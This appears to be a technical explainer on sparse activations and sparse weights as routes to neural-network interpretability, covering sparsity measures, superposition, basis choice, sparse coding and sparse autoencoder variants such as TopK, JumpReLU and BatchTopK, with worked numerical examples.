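# Sparse activations and sparse weights as two routes to interpretable neural networks

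## Zeros in the activations and zeros in the weights

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers, and people call it sparse when most of the numbers involved are zero. This can mean that only a few units respond to any given input (sparse activations) or that only a few of the possible connections between units exist (sparse weights). Engineers like both kinds because zeros save memory and arithmetic. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, like them because they can skip whatever is zero. A unit that is inactive on most inputs is easier to name because there are fewer activations to explain, and a unit with four incoming connections is easier to trace than one with four thousand.

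*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey that draws on more than 300 papers, cites 1988 work by Mozer and Smolensky as an early report that small networks, with tens to hundreds of parameters, are easier to interpret when they are sparse. The survey leaves open whether this carries over to models with millions or billions of parameters.

### One layer

Take a single layer,

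$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

Here $x$ is the list of input numbers, $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets (the biases), and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $j$ to unit $i$, and $y_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. Training sets $W$ and $b$, which then stay fixed, while $x$ and $y$ change with each new sentence or picture the network receives.

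A layer has sparse activations when most entries of $y$ are zero on any given input, though the zero entries vary between inputs. It has sparse weights when most entries of $W$ are exactly zero, and these stay zero for all inputs. Hoefler and colleagues use "model sparsity" for zeros whose pattern is the same on every pass through the network, and "ephemeral sparsity" for zeros that apply only to a particular example, such as those ReLU produces.

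Sparsity is usually measured by $L_0$, the number of nonzero entries, so a low $L_0$ means high sparsity. An $L_0$ figure is only useful if the reader knows what was counted. In the sparsest transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero across the whole model. For each input, about 1 in 4 activations is nonzero at the places where they limit activations. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, but Gao and colleagues class it as weight-dense because almost all of its weights are nonzero.

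Neither kind of sparsity brings the other with it. Four small matrices show this, all with $b = 0$ and the same input $x = (4, 1, 1, 1)$:

| Matrix $W$ | Nonzero weights, of 16 | Output $y$ | Active units, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal, −1 elsewhere | 16 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| identity | 4 | (4, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| all ones | 16 | (7, 7, 7, 7) | 4 |
| diagonal with entries 1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

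The matrix with −1 off the diagonal has no zero weights, and this density makes its output sparse. The first unit computes 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, and each of the others computes 1 − 4 − 1 − 1 = −5, which ReLU sets to zero. A unit in this layer fires only when its own input exceeds the sum of the other three, so at most one unit can fire if no input is negative. However, the input (−1, −1, −1, −1) makes all four units output 2. Activation sparsity depends on both the weights and the data, so measuring it requires running the network on a sample of inputs, while counting zero weights requires only the stored file.

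### Few units per input, few inputs per unit

A layer can have few active units on each input even if one of its units is active on every input. Suppose the layers in the table receive the four inputs that have a 4 in one position and 1s elsewhere, such as (4, 1, 1, 1). In the layer with −1 off the diagonal, a different unit fires alone on each input. In the layer with 1, −1, −1, −1 on the diagonal, the first unit fires on all four inputs and the other three never fire. Both layers have an activation $L_0$ of 1 per input, and both fill 4 of the 16 cells in a grid of units against inputs, so an average over the grid cannot distinguish them. A person who wants to label units needs a layer like the first, where the active unit identifies the input.

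Neuroscientists have names for this. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) lists population sparsity, where few neurons in a population fire at a given moment, and lifetime sparsity, where a neuron fires rarely over its lifetime, and adds connection sparsity as a further form. One formula can serve for population and lifetime sparsity alike. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes it from Vinje and Gallant:

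$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 / \left(\sum_i r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

For population sparseness, $r_i$ is the response of unit $i$ to one stimulus, and $n$ is the number of units. For lifetime sparseness, $r_i$ is the response of one unit to stimulus $i$, and $n$ is the number of stimuli. Both measures are 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one response is nonzero. Both toy layers have a population sparseness of 1 on every input. The first unit has a lifetime sparseness of 1 in the layer with −1 off the diagonal, but only 0.47 in the diagonal layer, where its responses are 4, 1, 1, 1.

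$L_0$ works well where zeros are exact, as they are after ReLU. Other quantities in a network are sums of many contributions and almost never land on zero. The main one is the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum of vectors that its layers read from and write to. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that $L_0$ treats an infinitesimal value just like a large one, so a little noise ruins it. For the residual stream Gao and colleagues therefore use kurtosis, which Hurley and Rickard define, for a vector with entries $a_1, \dots, a_n$, as the sum of the fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares:

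$$\kappa_4 = \frac{a_1^4 + a_2^4 + \dots + a_n^4}{(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_n^2)^2}.$$

Fourth powers exaggerate large entries, so kurtosis is high when a few entries hold most of the total. It is 1/4 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). The vector (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an $L_0$ of 4, the maximum for four entries, but a kurtosis of 0.999. Statisticians usually subtract the mean first and scale the result so that a Gaussian scores 3. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* applies a reduced kurtosis to neural responses and treats heavier tails than a Gaussian's as the sign of sparseness.

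Kurtosis has several flaws as a measure of sparsity. Hurley and Rickard test fifteen measures against six common-sense requirements, and $\kappa_4$ meets three of them. One requirement it fails is that sparsity should fall when part of a large entry is moved to a smaller one. Going from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the entries more equal, yet $\kappa_4$ rises slightly, from 0.656 to 0.659. (Two further failures, over duplicated entries and added zeros, disappear if $\kappa_4$ is multiplied by the number of entries.) It also changes little unless the vector is already very sparse. For a vector with $k$ ones and the rest zeros, $\kappa_4$ equals $1/k$, so halving the active entries from 100 to 50 raises it by only 0.01, while going from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.5. In their experiment, too, it hardly moved until the data were very sparse. A single enormous entry can also raise it, however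 even the others are. A rise in kurtosis is decent evidence that a few channels have come to dominate, but it does not give the number of channels in use. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, better known from income statistics, meets all six requirements.

### Describing one run and describing the program

Sparse activations shorten the description of one run of the network, while sparse weights shorten the description of the program that produces every run.

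Information theory can quantify this. The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen pioneered, prefers the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) explains that the early form of the principle divides this description into two parts: $L(M)$ bits for the model $M$, and $L(y \mid M)$ bits for the data $y$ given the model. The bits for the model are counted once, while the bits for the data grow with the number of data points.

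Suppose a layer has $n$ units and $k$ of them are active. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of active units, so specifying which set is active takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits. With 10 active units out of 1,000, that is about 78 bits. Adding the ten values at 16 bits each brings the total to about 238 bits, compared with 16,000 for all 1,000 activations. But each input has its own set of active units, so each needs a new description.

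The same arithmetic applies to weights. If the layer also has 1,000 inputs, it has $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ weights, and if 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, identifying the nonzero ones takes about 11,400 bits. Gao and colleagues give the figure as roughly $L_0 \log N$, the number of bits needed to write out the address of each nonzero weight separately. Hoefler and colleagues give the same figure for storing a sparse matrix by coordinates. In this example, the formula gives about 20,000 bits, which is too high because a list of addresses also records their order, which is unnecessary, but the formula has the right general form. With 16-bit values, the whole sparse layer takes about 27,400 bits, compared with 16 million for the dense one. The weights have to be described only once, while the active units have to be listed for each input. At 78 bits per list, after about 150 inputs these lists take more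 bits in total than identifying all the nonzero weights.

These two descriptions serve different purposes. Someone who has $W$, $b$ and $x$ can compute $y$ without further information. The list of active units is for a reader who will not do the computation, and it covers only that input. In a forum post announcing the paper under the same title, leogao (2025) (Gao's user name) described the circuits in weight-sparse models as "global rather than datapoint dependent". This is the benefit one expects from a short program, though a short program can still be hard to understand.

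Some methods charge for both parts explicitly. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) deals with dictionary learning, where one writes data $X$ as combinations $DR$ of learned patterns, or atoms, and minimises

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \|R\|_1 + \sum_k \|r_k\|_\infty.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes the coefficients of every sample. The last term penalizes the largest coefficient that atom $k$ takes on any sample, so it is zero only for an atom that no sample uses. In effect, it penalizes having the atom at all. This removes whole atoms rather than single weights, so it is at most loosely related to weight sparsity. Still, the two terms have the same division between a penalty per sample and a penalty per model.

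A lower $L_0$ also doesn't always mean a shorter description. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats sparsity as a special case of short description and notes that the two can diverge. Picking 8 active units out of a million takes about 144 bits, nearly twice the 78 bits for picking 10 out of 1,000, because identifying each unit in a larger dictionary takes more bits. A bigger dictionary can therefore lower activation $L_0$ while making the description of every run longer.

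### Features, superposition and circuits

The counts above are of the network's units, which are often not the things worth naming. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) observes that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that its parts are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. A reader would like to name features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. These directions may or may not line up with single units.

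One suggested reason why it often fails to line up is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. Braun and colleagues work with a toy model of it, first published by Nelson Elhage and others in 2022:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The input $x$ lists the strengths of the features. $W$ compresses them into fewer dimensions, and $W^\top$ and the ReLU must recover them. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Then $W^\top W$ has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, much like the dense 4 by 4 matrix above. With $b = 0$, a lone feature (1, 0, 0) produces (1, −1/2, −1/2) before the ReLU and (1, 0, 0) after it, a perfect recovery. Two features at once, (1, 1, 0), come back at half strength, as (1/2, 1/2, 0). All three at once, (1, 1, 1), cancel to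 (0, 0, 0). So the scheme works well only if features are rarely present together, that is, if their activations are sparse.

The drawback is that both hidden units are polysemantic. One responds to all three features, and the other responds to two of them in opposite directions. All nine entries of $W^\top W$ are also nonzero, even though each feature has to affect only its own copy in the output.

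Researchers only have hypotheses about how much superposition occurs in real networks. Gao and colleagues describe superposition as the idea that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled sparse network, and call it one hypothesised cause of uninterpretable neurons. A common response is the sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features.

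Besides naming features, researchers need to find how features compute one another. To do this they look for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Definitions differ in how small the units are. Gao and colleagues use very small nodes, such as a single neuron or one channel (one coordinate) of the residual stream as a layer reads or writes it, and they count each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. The smallest circuit through a neuron, which reads one channel and writes one channel, has 3 nodes and 2 edges. Under this definition a zero weight is a missing edge, so the number of edges to inspect depends directly on the weight $L_0$.

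### Zeros depend on the basis

Whether an entry in a weight matrix is zero depends on both the network and the coordinates used to describe it. The architecture fixes the coordinates in some parts of the network and allows a choice in others.

The residual stream is the important case where the choice of basis is free. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of a token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes to it by adding. Because these operations are linear, the stream has no privileged basis. One can rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

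The identity matrix from the table shows what this does to zeros. Let it read from a residual stream with four channels, and rotate the stream by

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $H$ is its own inverse. The stream now carries $Hx$ instead of $x$, so the layer's weight matrix must change from the identity to $H$. The layer's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(HHx) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the network still computes the same function. However, the weight matrix now has 16 nonzero entries instead of 4. The activations in the stream also become less sparse. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and the kurtosis drops from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of 1/4.

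The same trick fails at the neurons, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Take $z = (1, -1, -1, -1)$. Applying ReLU and then $H$ gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), while applying $H$ and then ReLU gives (0, 1, 1, 1). Neurons therefore have their own basis, which makes an exact zero there meaningful, while a zero in the residual stream has no such meaning unless something else gives it one.

Limiting the weight $L_0$ during training rules out rotations that fill the matrices, so of the many equivalent ways to write the function, training has to find one with few nonzero entries. Gao and colleagues also had to replace LayerNorm, the standard normalisation step applied to the stream before a layer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average over channels, which turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into a vector proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1). They used RMSNorm, which only rescales, so a channel at zero stays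 at zero.

### Sparse connections between features

A feature that activates sparsely may still depend on thousands of earlier features. A report on early-stage work, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, compares this to reading a function in a computer program, which is easier to understand with ten inputs than with ten thousand. Connection sparsity would help. It means that most features do not affect most other features, whether or not the stored weights are zero.

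Leo Gao of OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of sparsity in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In activation sparsity, each feature activates on only a few inputs. In circuit sparsity, Gao's name for connection sparsity, most features have no connection to most other features. In weight sparsity, most of the weights are zero. Gao adds that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if we treat the sparse model's neurons and residual channels as the features.

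That proviso matters a good deal, because if two units each stand for three unrelated features, a single nonzero weight between them may link nine pairs of features. The implication also covers only direct connections. If each unit takes input from four units in the layer before it, a unit can depend on up to 4,096 units six layers back.

There is no implication in the other direction. Suppose one layer writes its four units into the residual stream through $H$ and the next layer reads them out through $H$. All 32 stored weights are nonzero, but the product of the two matrices, which gives the virtual weights from units to units, is the identity matrix. Each unit therefore affects exactly one unit downstream, though this is hard to see from the stored matrices without multiplying them.

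Gao treats weight sparsity as one of several ways to get sparse connections, and names Jacobian sparse autoencoders as another. With zero weights, he says, the interactions are definitely sparse and include no interference weights (connections that exist only because features overlap), but the models are very expensive to train.

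## How activations are made sparse

Most methods for producing sparse activations start from existing vectors, such as images or the residual stream of a trained language model. They rewrite each vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. The hard part is choosing which patterns to use for each vector.

### Sparse coding

The idea comes from vision research. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They treated a patch of an image $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, and looked for the functions and coefficients $a_i$ that minimise

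$$E = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big(I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. Three penalty functions $S$, including $|x|$ and $\log(1+x^2)$, gave similar results. The basis functions are the same for every image, like weights, while the coefficients change from image to image, like activations.

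No simple formula gives the best coefficients, so each image needs its own optimisation. The coefficients have to settle at values where, up to constant factors,

$$b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\, a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma} S'(a_i/\sigma) = 0.$$

Here $b_i$ measures how well the image matches $\phi_i$, and $C_{ij}$ measures the overlap between $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$. The sum corrects each coefficient for what the other active functions already contribute.

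The three features at 120 degrees from the previous section show what this correction does. When features 1 and 2 were both active, a single pass returned them at half strength, as (1/2, 1/2, 0), because it uses only the matches $b$ and sets negative ones to zero. The overlap between any two of these directions is −1/2, so when the penalty is tiny the equation for feature 1 becomes $a_1 = 1/2 + a_2/2$. Repeating the update raises both coefficients from 1/2 to 3/4, then to 7/8, and on toward the correct value of 1.

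The basis functions are learned in an outer loop. Olshausen and Field solved for the coefficients of 100 image patches, adjusted the basis functions slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeated this about 4,000 times. They used 192 functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten nature photographs. Most of the learned functions were small oriented edges, similar to the receptive fields of simple cells. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 when the same inference used random functions. So inference makes the coefficients somewhat sparse even with random functions, and learning the functions makes them sparser.

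### k winners in one pass

Solving an optimisation problem for every input is slow. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) replaces it with a single pass. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. The k-sparse version computes $z = W^\top x + b$, keeps the $k$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs the input from what remains. Only these $k$ units receive training updates. This selection rule is also called k-winners-take-all.

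Makhzani and Frey derived the design from an algorithm that alternates between two steps: guess which units are active, then solve for their values. Their network makes the guess once, and replaces the second step with ordinary gradient training. They also proved a condition under which one guess is enough. If all patterns have length 1, $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two patterns, and the true coefficients range from $z_1$ down to $z_k$, the top $k$ entries are the right ones whenever

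$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}.$$

With ten equally strong patterns, no two patterns in the dictionary may overlap by more than 0.05. If the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, the limit drops to 0.025. This is a strict requirement for a large dictionary, though the guess can be right even when the condition fails. In the 120-degree example, one pass finds the correct two units, but their values are wrong, and the theorem does not guarantee correct values.

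Some earlier autoencoders penalised units for firing too often across the dataset, an approach called lifetime sparsity. Makhzani and Frey objected that this does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Their rule guarantees one by keeping only the $k$ largest activations, but it allows a unit to be active on every input or on none. With $k = 15$ on images of handwritten digits, a few units could be selected early and receive all the training, leaving the others inactive. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting at $k = 100$ and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

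### The L1 autoencoder and its two faults

The sparse autoencoders that researchers began fitting to language models in 2023 kept the single pass but went back to a penalty. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, they compute

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

and minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

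The entries of $z$ are usually called latents, and their number is much larger than $d$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature. The values before the ReLU are called pre-activations. $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. It is used in place of $L_0$, which changes only in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

This substitute charges for the size of a latent as well as for its being active, which causes shrinkage. Suppose $x$ contains a single feature of strength $g$ and the decoder has exactly the right direction with length 1. The best value $a$ for the latent then minimises

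$$(g - a)^2 + \lambda a,$$

so $a = g - \lambda/2$. With $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ the autoencoder reports 1/2, an example that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, also use. The subtraction is the same at every strength, so a feature of strength 10 loses 5%, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.5 vanishes. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey derive the same pattern of a constant loss that kills weak features entirely.

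The L1 penalty also has a loophole. Divide the encoder's weights and bias by a positive number $c$, and multiply the decoder's weights by $c$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u/c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)/c$, every latent becomes $c$ times smaller, and the decoder scales it back up:

$$(cW_{\text{dec}})(z/c) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z.$$

Dividing the latents by $c > 1$ and multiplying the decoder weights by $c$ leaves the output and the error unchanged, but reduces the $L_1$ penalty by a factor of $c$. With $c = 10$, the latents (3, 0, 0, 2.2) become (0.3, 0, 0, 0.22), and their $L_1$ norm drops from 5.2 to 0.52. Their $L_0$ stays at 2, so they are no sparser. Without a further constraint, training can drive the penalty towards zero this way.

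The usual remedy is to fix every decoder column at length 1. Another is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder column before adding up the penalty, so that shrinking the latent and lengthening the column to compensate doesn't lower the penalty. Olshausen and Field had earlier used a similar safeguard, adjusting the lengths of their basis functions to keep the variance of every coefficient equal.

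### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI brought back Makhzani and Frey's rule to deal with shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), they replaced the ReLU with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, with no L1 term to shrink the latents or reward rescaling. The choice of $k$ directly sets the $L_0$ per input.

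In a small example with $k = 2$, four latents and three input channels, the input is $x = (3, 1, 2)$, there are no biases, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. Each pre-activation is therefore the dot product of $x$ with its latent's direction.

| Latent | Decoder column | Pre-activation | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
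| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 3\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3,\ 1.32,\ 1.76).$$

The squared error is $0.32^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.16$, about 1% of the squared length of $x$. All four pre-activations are positive, so a plain ReLU would keep all four latents and give (3, 2.32, 3.76), with a squared error of 4.84. Latent 4 overlaps with latents 2 and 3, so keeping all of them counts the same content twice. Even $k = 3$ gives an error of 3.2. Gao and colleagues saw something similar in trained autoencoders. When they raised $k$ after training, the error fell slightly at first and then got much worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once largely removed the problem.

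To check for shrinkage, they froze the choice of active latents and searched for the values that would give the best reconstruction. On average, this increased the latents of the ReLU autoencoders, which were trained with an L1 penalty, but not those of the TopK autoencoders. The new values closed only part of the gap in error between the two, so shrinkage explained only part of the ReLU autoencoders' higher error. TopK also had a lower error at a given $L_0$, and its advantage grew with the number of latents.

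At this scale, up to 90% of latents still went dead (stopped firing) when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. But replacing GPT-4's original activations with this autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

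Gao and colleagues acknowledge that TopK is also limited because it assigns exactly $k$ latents to every token, however simple or complicated. In the example above, the input (3, 0.1, 0.2) has pre-activations of 3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.22. TopK keeps latent 4 at 0.22, although latent 1 alone would describe this input almost completely.

### JumpReLU

A threshold allows the number of active latents to vary between inputs. The JumpReLU function sets a pre-activation to zero if it is below a threshold $\theta$, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The threshold therefore determines which latents are active without changing their estimated strength. With $\theta = 2.1$ for every latent, the first example input keeps latents 1 and 4 at 3 and 2.2, while the second keeps only latent 1. An ordinary ReLU with its bias lowered by 2.1 would keep the same latents, but would reduce the first input's values to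 0.9 and 0.1.

The gated autoencoders of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had already used two linked encoders, one to decide which features are active and one to estimate how strongly. They needed about half as many active features as the L1 version for a comparable reconstruction, but up to 50% more computation per training step. Because the two encoders share weights, the design is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU.

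Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used JumpReLU directly, with one learned threshold per latent, and penalised $L_0$ itself:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0.$$

For a single input, this loss has no useful gradient with respect to $\theta$, because a small change in the threshold usually changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly, since moving the threshold always pushes a few pre-activations across it. Its derivative for latent $i$ is

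$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation, $d_i$ is the decoder column, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction is lost when the latent drops out just at its threshold. If this is less than $\lambda$, the latent isn't worth its cost there and training raises the threshold. If it is more, training lowers it. In practice the method estimates the derivative from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

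On Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK autoencoders at a given sparsity, and often slightly better. Gao and colleagues had found TopK best among the methods they compared, so each group's comparison favored its own method. JumpReLU is also simpler to compute because it treats each latent separately, while TopK has to rank them.

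Neither method controls lifetime sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both produce more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders do. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, fewer than 80 (under 0.06%) fired this often, but each takes up a place in the codes of many tokens.

An autoencoder with a better trade-off between $L_0$ and error is not necessarily more useful. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible input its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with $k = 1$, without revealing any structure. According to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which barely increases once activations are large, improved the trade-off but made the features significantly less interpretable.

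### Variants in use in 2026

Research from 2026 mostly uses the plain L1 autoencoder as a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on JumpReLU and BatchTopK because of their popularity and their results on SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK on three language models. It sets a target of 80 or 160 active latents for all but the ReLU version. TopK also remains in use, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) trains it alongside ReLU and BatchTopK on the image model DINOv3.

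BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each input. For a batch of $B$ inputs, it keeps the $kB$ largest pre-activations, so each input has $k$ active latents on average. If the two example inputs above form a batch and $k = 1.5$, BatchTopK keeps the three largest of the eight pre-activations, which are 3, 3 and 2.2. The first input then has two active latents and the second has one.

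BatchTopK has the drawback of making an input's code depend on the other inputs in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses it only during training, then switches to a fixed threshold estimated from the training statistics. The activation function then works like a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent.

Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction target and can be combined with any of these selection rules. It orders the latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then a longer prefix, and so on up to the full dictionary. *VFUSE* (2026) writes the loss as

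$$\sum_i w_i \|x - \hat{x}^{(i)}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ uses only the latents in prefix $i$, and $w_i$ is that prefix's weight. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the aim is to keep a general concept from splitting into many narrower ones. The early latents have to describe every input without help from the later ones, which favours broad features. *VFUSE* and *Mind the Tail* also keep the decoder columns at length 1, although their TopK-style selection has no L1 penalty for rescaling to exploit.

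### What a single pass misses

All these autoencoders estimate their latents in one pass, whereas sparse coding finds them by solving an optimisation problem for each input. Researchers call the one-pass approach amortised inference. A function that maps inputs to latents is trained once, and applying it then takes little compute. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with solving the problem for each input.

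*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero when $N$ features share $M < N$ dimensions and at least two can be active together. The 120-degree example shows why. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the pair's output from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1, 1, 0), but a lone feature would then be recovered as 2 instead of 1.

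The general proof leaves out the biases, which do not affect the conclusion, so the pre-activations for two features together are the sum of those for each alone. Latent 1 should have the value 1 when feature 1 is present, whether alone or with feature 2, so feature 2 must contribute zero to latent 1. The same holds for every other pair of features, so the matrix from features to pre-activations must be diagonal, with rank $N$. But the features reach the encoder through only $M$ dimensions, so the rank can't exceed $M$, which is less than $N$. TopK and JumpReLU cannot close the gap either, because the argument concerns only the values of active latents, which they pass through unchanged.

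The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. In artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, sparse coding recovered the true codes over 10% better than an L1 autoencoder, as measured by correlation. On real activations from GPT-2, O'Neill and Klindt made a smaller change, giving the encoder an extra hidden layer. This lowered the normalised error from 0.062 to 0.051, with about 40 active latents in both cases, and the features were about as easy to explain. But 71% of the latents in the ordinary autoencoder and 66% in the deeper one were dead, so this comparison is weak evidence about well-trained autoencoders. O'Neill and Klindt did not measure the gap for TopK or JumpReLU on GPT-2.

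One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that a more powerful one might find features the language model doesn't use. The next layer reads the residual stream through a linear map, so a feature that takes many rounds of optimisation to detect may be unavailable to it. O'Neill and Klindt think this is too cautious, because the activations are the product of many layers of computation. One can also keep a trained decoder and replace only the encoder with an optimisation procedure at test time. This did best in their artificial tests when the true dictionary was known.

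### Weights, transcoders and softmax linear units

A sparse autoencoder does not change the weights of the model under study. Researchers record the model's activations and train a separate network on them, and this network normally has dense weights. GPT-2 small has 768 channels in its residual stream, so an autoencoder with 32,768 latents needs about 25 million encoder weights and as many decoder weights. The losses above don't push any of these weights to zero, so almost all of them are nonzero even if only 128 latents are active on a token and the other 99.6% are zero.

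Transcoders have the same parts but a different target. A transcoder reads the input $x$ of a layer and tries to predict that layer's output $m(x)$, usually for an MLP layer (the part of a transformer that contains the neurons). With an L1 penalty, the loss is

$$\|m(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}})\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

and TopK or JumpReLU can replace the penalty as before. An autoencoder on the layer's output can list the features there, but the layer's own dense computation still lies between them and the input. In a transcoder, the encoder weights give the input direction that activates each latent, and the decoder column gives what the latent adds to the output. But a transcoder is still an imitation, and it may reach the same output by a different route from the original layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained autoencoders at three places in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B,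 and transcoders as well, in two sizes each, which makes 256 networks in total.

Softmax linear units put the pressure towards sparse activations inside the language model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in 2022 as a replacement for the usual activation function in MLP layers, and trained transformers with them from scratch. The function is

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

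The activation function multiplies each value by its softmax (its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials), so large values suppress smaller ones. The input (4, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). No value becomes exactly zero, so the first vector's $L_0$ stays the same, but its kurtosis rises from 0.72 to 0.999. The Anthropic design then applies a LayerNorm, which can scale small values back up, so information spread thinly over many neurons can still pass through.

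Here the language model learns its weights together with the new function, so the weights change, but they remain dense. The weight-sparse transformers from the previous section also limit activations within the model, using AbsTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the values with the largest magnitude.

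## What sparse activations let a reader explain

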